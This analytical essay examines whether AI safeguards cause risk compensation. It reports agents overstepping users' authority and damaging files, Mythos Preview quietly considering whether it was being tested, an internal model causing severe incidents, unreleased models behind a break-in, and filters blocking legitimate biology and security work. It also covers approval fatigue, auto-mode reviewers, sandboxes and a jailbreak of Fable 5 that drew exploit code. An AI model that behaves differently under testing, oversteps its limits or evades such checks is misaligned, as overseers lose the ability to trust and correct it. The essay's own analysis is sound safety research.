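A more basic objection is that testing a product's components separately can't show that the product is safe in use. Harm depends on what the model can access, how long it runs, what other software it interacts with and who monitors it. A model and a filter might each pass their tests and still fail together in a setting nobody tested.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a model whose worrying behaviour was missed in testing. Before letting employees use it as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours with about a dozen quick assessments, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and approved it. The most worrying behaviour came to light only during monitored internal use. Every version that employees used, including those that caused severe incidents, had appeared less risky than models like Opus 4.6 on tests of its inclinations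 and decisions.

Anthropic says that its automated tester struggles to imitate very long sessions, and that many of the worst behaviours are rare. The company's main behavioural audit runs 2,600 sessions per model. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, an audit of that size would have a 77% chance of missing it, even if the sessions were perfectly realistic. At that rate, a million sessions of ordinary use would produce about 100 cases.

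Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test without mentioning this in its output. Anthropic thinks this rate is low enough for the results to be reasonably informative. It is still a source of bias that crash records don't have, because drivers in real crashes aren't being tested.

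Despite this objection, the tests are useful because they can show that a safeguard fails, as in the computer-use test, where it did nothing to stop a persistent attacker. They can also be made closer to the real product. Anthropic's browser test included external safeguards, while its alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 focused on the model itself and didn't cover changes due to such safeguards. But estimating harm, even from a test of the complete product, also requires data from outside the laboratory on how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary work and how often the person in charge notices when one succeeds.

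## Usage records of AI agents

Developers' tests leave out users, who may grow careless, but records of agents at work include them. Programming agents have the best records, because the software that runs them can log every command and every time a person steps in.

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed millions of interactions with its models. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and time each *turn*, which lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only single actions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the data, so Claude judged such things as how complex a task was. The study, published in February, had three main findings about Claude Code:

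- Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.
- Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.
- The longest turns, measured by the length that only one in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. They then shortened somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

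### Carelessness, trust or a different way of watching

Users may be getting careless, or they may trust the agent because it has worked well. Anthropic favours another explanation, that users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene.

If users are getting careless, they should catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes, and harm per action should rise. If the agent has earned users' trust, they should relax mainly on the kinds of work it does reliably, and harm per action should stay level or fall. If users have changed how they supervise, interruptions should rise as approvals fall, and users should still catch most serious mistakes, though sometimes only after the agent has begun to act.

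The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that users are not simply being careless. Users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step, which they could have refused if they were approving each one, so the same number of corrections produces more interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People mostly interrupt for reasons other than danger, most commonly to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

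Usage by Anthropic's own staff gives some support to trust as an explanation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent can delete something important while successfully completing a task. The study has no record of harm, which would be needed to tell the three explanations apart.

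*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected independent logs of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate was stable over time, although it wasn't tracked by each user's experience. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the code that users kept rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in that code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. Users who left all the writing to the agent corrected it about as often as other users did, but their corrections didn't bring its code up to the standard of human-written code.

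*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use AI agents. While 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did this more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how carefully they review actions.

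Developers may closely supervise the quality of an agent's work but hardly supervise its safety. In the same survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

### Why these logs don't measure risk compensation

The Anthropic study did not turn a safeguard on for some users and off for others, and the models, product, tasks and users were all changing at the same time. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may simply reflect users finding the setting.

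Selection is a problem here too. The curve for automatic approval covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Also, someone who checks less because the agent makes fewer mistakes isn't necessarily compensating for a safeguard. The adaptive cruise control experiments compared the same task with and without the system. These logs contain no such comparison, so they can't be used to estimate *b*.

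### Permission prompts wear out

Permission prompts require the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. This safeguard works only if users read the prompts, and they read less carefully as they see more of them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and the prompts could arguably have reduced oversight because some users stopped paying attention.

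High approval rates prove little about whether users are careless, though they are the usual evidence. Users approve 97% of prompts in the latest figures, but a perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of commands were safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a better test. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

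Fatigue explains the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why people missed 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have already had the habit before the test. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a developer protecting a real customer database would probably do better.

People also skip the permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In the formula, inattention makes the safeguard less effective where it applies, while these rules reduce its coverage, *c*.

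Independent studies also found weaknesses in user review. *Options, Not Clicks* found that only 3 of 16 participants in a 2026 study read such prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear, with some reports having both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found through interviews and a survey that repeated approval could reflect fatigue or time pressure, and it advises against treating such approval as a lasting preference.

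Showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people read them. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who reviewed all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model approved the safest eight and people reviewed only the other ten, they blocked 53.9%. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, and some of the seven actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

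### Replacing the prompts

One replacement is automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

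The other is a restricted environment, or *sandbox*. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out stolen files, and one with free access to files could escape the restrictions. Within those limits, the agent can work without asking for permission, and the protection doesn't depend on someone paying attention.

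Cursor, which makes a programming tool with its own agents, has built both kinds of protection. The published comparisons all come from the companies themselves:

| Safeguard and measure | Before, or with manual approval | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandbox: number of prompts | 100 (index) | 16 |
| Anthropic's auto mode: dangerous test commands stopped | 13.6% | 89% |
| Anthropic's auto mode: flagged sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% |
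| Cursor's Auto-review: actions blocked | About 40% at some business customers | About 4% of reviewed actions |

The first and last rows measure interruptions, not harm. Cursor's two figures aren't comparable, since one covers actions at a few customers and the other covers only the small share of actions that reach the reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats now include at least one interruption. They tested the reviewer on thousands of labelled actions but don't report how many dangerous ones it let through.

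Anthropic reported that in an early test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The company said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that even at the later rate of 89%, it misses 11% of dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), by outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues, stress-tests auto mode. Yan cites a test with deliberately ambiguous requests in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

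The figures from real sessions are limited as evidence because Anthropic didn't assign users to auto mode at random and examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. If those systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse per session. Nobody outside the company can rule that out without the flagging rates.

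### How much more autonomy would cancel the gain

Auto mode bundles a reviewer with the ability to work longer without a person. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no checks and users in the rest stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did. About 90% of dangerous commands would get through before auto mode and 11% after it, so agents would have to attempt roughly eight times as many to cancel the gain. On the more pessimistic assumption that real users stop half of the dangerous commands in sessions with checks and auto mode misses 17%, agents would still have to attempt 3.7 times as many.

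That is a wide margin for the average user, but a careful user who used to stop 95% of dangerous commands would see more than three times as many get through.

The known growth in use is much smaller than either multiple. Anthropic says that, among its business customers, developers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although busier developers may be more likely to adopt it. But the number of code changes doesn't measure what else the agents do. Some customers now leave them running overnight, and neither company reports whether people have begun to delegate more dangerous work. Exposure is also growing for other reasons. In a later Anthropic study, users averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

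### A rollout that would settle it

A company could introduce a safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and compare them with the groups still waiting. Researchers have already used similar designs to study output. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared software projects that adopted agents early with those that adopted them later or never, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared engineers at Microsoft who took up two agents with others who didn't. The adopters in both studies selected themselves, which random timing would prevent. It would be better to assign whole teams than individuals, because colleagues share code and copy each other's settings.

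The company would need to record harm per action and also the number and kind of actions. Here is an invented result for two groups of 1,000 users over a week, where "sensitive" actions are those that reach outside the project:

| | Without the safeguard | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | +50% |
| Sensitive actions | 50,000 | 150,000 | +200% |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 75 | −25% |
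| Incidents per 10,000 actions | 1.0 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Incidents per 10,000 sensitive actions | 20 | 5 | −75% |

The safeguard makes each sensitive action 75% safer, but people attempt three times as many, so if all the harm comes from these actions, total harm falls by only a quarter. A company that published only the last row would describe the safeguard accurately but omit most of what users did with it.

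To estimate *b*, the company could also have the automatic reviewer record what it would have blocked in the waiting group, without blocking anything. This would measure the engineering effect. If the reviewer would have stopped 80 of the 100 incidents, and sensitive actions became 75% safer in practice, *b* would be about 0.06. Most of the lost benefit would then come from greater exposure rather than careless supervision.

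Serious harm is rare, so only a large developer could run this trial. Reliably detecting that a safeguard halves serious harm would take about 75 incidents across two equal groups. If there is one incident per 10,000 sessions without the safeguard, each group would need around 500,000 sessions, and more if the company assigns whole teams to the groups. Anthropic used a sample of that size for one part of its February study.

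Anthropic may already have the records for a rough test of whether harm and delegation change when auto mode becomes the default. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, while large business customers still had to opt in. By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The order wasn't random, but Anthropic could compare each group before and after its default changed.

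## What happened after AI products were launched with safeguards

No AI developer seems to have published a trial like that, so the closest thing to crash records for AI products is the history of particular launches. These histories are skewed toward failures, because a filter that works leaves nothing for the news to report. Companies also seldom publish how often people use a feature, so the risk per use can rarely be calculated from a count of incidents.

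Four products are worth comparing because their main safeguards arrived at very different times. OpenAI's Sora 2 had them at launch. Microsoft added them to Recall after public criticism but before wide release. Grok's image editing got them about two weeks after launch, and ChatGPT got its protections for teenagers almost three years after launch.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app for generating and sharing short videos with sound. The most obvious risk it added was convincing fake footage of real people. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every video carried a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin. Users could put another living person in a video only if that person had recorded a "cameo" and allowed them to use it.

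The first big controversy involved cartoon characters, which the cameo rule didn't cover. Within days, users had made videos of a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu, according to *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to let rights holders decide how Sora could use their characters, and suggested he hadn't expected the outcry. The cameo rule didn't cover dead people either. In October, OpenAI stopped users from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones.

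Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the safeguards blocked or how many fake videos of living people got through, so we can't conclude that the safeguards worked and that harm appeared only where they didn't apply. Tools for removing the watermark appeared online within days. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user who tested the metadata disputed OpenAI's claim that all Sora videos carried it. Gaps like these matter more if people get used to seeing labels and come to trust videos without them. *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that not every American state gives people a right to control the use of their likeness, so lawsuits won't give a full count of the harm.

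OpenAI later loosened some of the limits. At launch, all outputs had a visible watermark, but OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* mentions visible watermarks on "many" outputs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates that document to 23 March 2026. By then, OpenAI also let users make videos from photos of friends and family if the uploader stated that the people shown had consented.

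OpenAI described the photo feature as part of what it could offer as it strengthened Sora's guardrails. Trammell's model predicts this kind of risk compensation. But the new feature had stricter filters than cameos and always watermarked its videos, so it may not have raised the overall risk. Sora was no longer available by 26 April, which left little time to find out.

None of the three comparisons can be made for Sora from the public record. OpenAI never released the app without safeguards, and it hasn't published the counts of harmful videos needed to compare Sora 2 with its predecessor.

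### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rare case in which outsiders could estimate both the number of harmful uses and the total number of uses. On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok. Users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the result publicly. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic images of real people, but Grok still carried out many requests to undress them.

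The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the first eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. SpaceDaily reports the group's estimate that 23,000 appeared to depict children.

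With a sample that large, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could plausibly be from 18,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for images that the analysis misclassified. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported a lower figure, at least 1.8 million, but it covers nine days and only images of women.

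According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January and, on 14 January, added technical limits on using it to undress people. Charging for the feature reduces exposure but doesn't make each use safer, while the technical limits should reduce the harm per use. The campaign group's count ended just before the first change, so it can't show whether either change worked. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images of people after telling it that those people did not consent. A second sample of public images from February would have shown how much difference the changes made.

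People could already make such images with specialised apps, so the new feature didn't cause all 3 million. But it probably caused most of them, because it was free at first, needed no skill and published the results on a large social network. Several countries responded by banning Grok.

### Recall and ChatGPT's teenage users

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything that appeared on their screen. Microsoft planned to release it on new PCs that June and stressed that the screenshots would stay on the computer. Security researchers then showed that a malicious program running on the user's account could read the text Recall had extracted from the screenshots.

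Microsoft postponed Recall and didn't make it widely available until April 2025. The new version is off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts its screenshots, checks the user's identity before showing them, and tries to leave out passwords and card numbers.

The original design never reached the public, so there are no data thefts from it to count. The two designs can be compared only through inspection and testing, which show that the later one is much harder to attack. They can't show how much harm the delay prevented, because that depends on how many people would have used the original and how many attackers would have targeted it. Journalists who tested a preview also found that the new filter sometimes let card numbers be saved.

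The redesign does less to protect people who message a Recall user. The user chooses whether to turn the feature on, but they have no say in whether its screenshots capture their messages. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal started blocking such screenshots by default on Windows.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 with general content safeguards but no parental controls, and added protections for teenagers much later. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility in court and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But it had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that tests that use only short exchanges would miss.

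OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates users' ages and applies stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18.

Age estimation may matter more than the parental controls because it covers more accounts. If parents linked a tenth of teenagers' accounts (an invented figure), even perfect controls could prevent only about a tenth of the harm. The share might be even lower, because parents who set up controls may already supervise their children closely.

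In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people a week. The figure measures how many people in danger use ChatGPT, not how many it helps or harms. OpenAI didn't give a separate figure for teenagers.

In principle, researchers could compare ChatGPT before and after OpenAI added safety controls. They would need data on harm to teenagers in both periods, and they would have to separate the effect of the controls from that of GPT-5, a new model that OpenAI had introduced only weeks before the controls.

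### Limiting who can use a model

A developer can also reduce risk by limiting who has access. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it called both its best-aligned and its riskiest model, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic says it decided against a general release because the model's capabilities had increased so much. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had never before published a model card without making the model commercially available.

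Access limits can fail, just as filters can. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had gained access to the model within weeks.

The restricted release also reduced existing harm, which a filter can't do. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model.

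But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to open-source projects, only 75 had been patched by then. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. So the security benefit is probably real but delayed, and no one has counted the attacks it prevented.

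In June, Anthropic began selling one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it has done the same with later versions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone, with strong filters | $10 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Approved partners, with fewer filters | $10 |
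| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone, with strong filters | $8 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations, with fewer filters | $8 |

In seven months, access to this class of model expanded from about 50 organisations to anyone who could pay, and the price fell to about a third of what it had been. Opportunities for misuse must have grown enormously, so the filters have to stop a very large share of misuse just to keep total harm at its April level.

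The filters' effect is hard to measure from a split release, in which the same model is used with and without them, because the two groups of users are very different. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations have access to the version without filters. If they rarely misuse it, the vetting could be the reason, and their record wouldn't show how the public would behave without filters.

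Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

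Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the safeguards failed to block something they were set to block, but the failure gave attackers no new ability. A test that only counts bypasses would treat this one the same as a bypass that revealed a new way to attack a power grid. Anthropic and several other companies have since started drafting a severity scale that includes how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow.

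### The cost in blocked work

Strong filters also block legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the problem is difficult in cybersecurity because the same skills can help or harm, so safeguards have to be both strong and precise.

Because attackers are rare, most people affected by the filters are probably harmless. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure) and that the filters catch every one. If they intervene in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5, then 499 of every 500 interventions affect someone who meant no harm. These users still get an answer from an older model, so they lose less than they would if they were refused outright.

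Since launching Fable 5, Anthropic has made its safeguards intervene less often. In August, it retrained the biology filter, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, the new filters on Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*.

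Part of the 60% drop comes from a looser rule rather than better filters, because Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which it had previously blocked. Another part may just reverse an earlier increase, since the filter added after the Amazon report had flagged more harmless coding requests.

The remaining restrictions mostly affect people in a few professions. Fable 5.1 still passes life sciences research and development to an older model, along with several security tasks, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system with the owner's permission). Approved users could do this work with Mythos 5.1, but at launch only certain American organisations had access.

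More capable models may make the problem worse. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and its filters are still more likely to intervene than those on the less capable Opus 5.

The ratio R leaves out most of the value lost when safeguards block useful work, but some of that work would have prevented harm. If a filter stops a hospital's security team from finding a flaw that a criminal later exploits, the damage should count as part of the filter's net effect. Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens.

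### Would the companies have held these models back?

If safeguards allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld from general release, their benefit should be measured against what the company would have done without them, not against an unprotected general release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected general release would cause 100 units of harm a year, and a release to a few partners would cause 2. If safeguards prevent 95% of the harm from a general release, 5 units remain. That is 95 fewer than without safeguards, but 3 more than if the company had released the model only to its partners.

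Anthropic's statements suggest that it would have withheld Fable 5 from the public without the safeguards. On 22 May, the company said it hadn't released this class of model to the public because no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) also gives Fable's safeguards as the reason the company can offer it to all users.

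The company moved from "no company" to "robust enough" in 18 days, which raises some doubt about whether it waited for adequate safeguards or chose a standard that fit its launch date. In support of its account, the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, and outsiders it invited to attack the filters found no method that defeated them across the board in over 1,000 hours of testing. But the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards such a method in a brief initial test.

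The harm added by an early release also depends on how long the model would otherwise have been held back. Anthropic says waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed Fable 5's general release by "weeks or months". In the invented example, the early release adds 3 units of harm a year, so releasing two months early adds only half a unit, provided the later version would have been equally safe. Withholding the model permanently would have prevented more harm, but only until another developer released something similar. Anthropic expected many companies to have such models soon.

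OpenAI has also delayed a model and then released it with limits. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outpacing safety. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold but would soon be widely available. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would initially get Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

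In August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Whether or not Anthropic is right, safeguards can affect how long a company continues without pausing, as well as how safe each release is.

In Trammell's model, safeguards can increase risk only if companies show restraint, and these cases are the best public evidence that they do. They aren't proof, because companies have other reasons to limit a release. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch because the company might not have enough computing capacity. Its unreleased "Model 2" may not have been held back for safety either, since the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

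The restraint may now be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

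OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow time for more security. Neither company said whether it has a finished model waiting for better safeguards. If one does, a breakthrough in filters or monitoring could lead to the model's release, which could increase the risk to the public.

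Keeping a model inside the company is a limited safeguard because it prevents customers from misusing the model but doesn't prevent the model from causing harm while employees use it. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. Unreleased models were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If developers keep more of their strongest models to themselves, the public record of incidents could look better even while the risk inside the companies grows.
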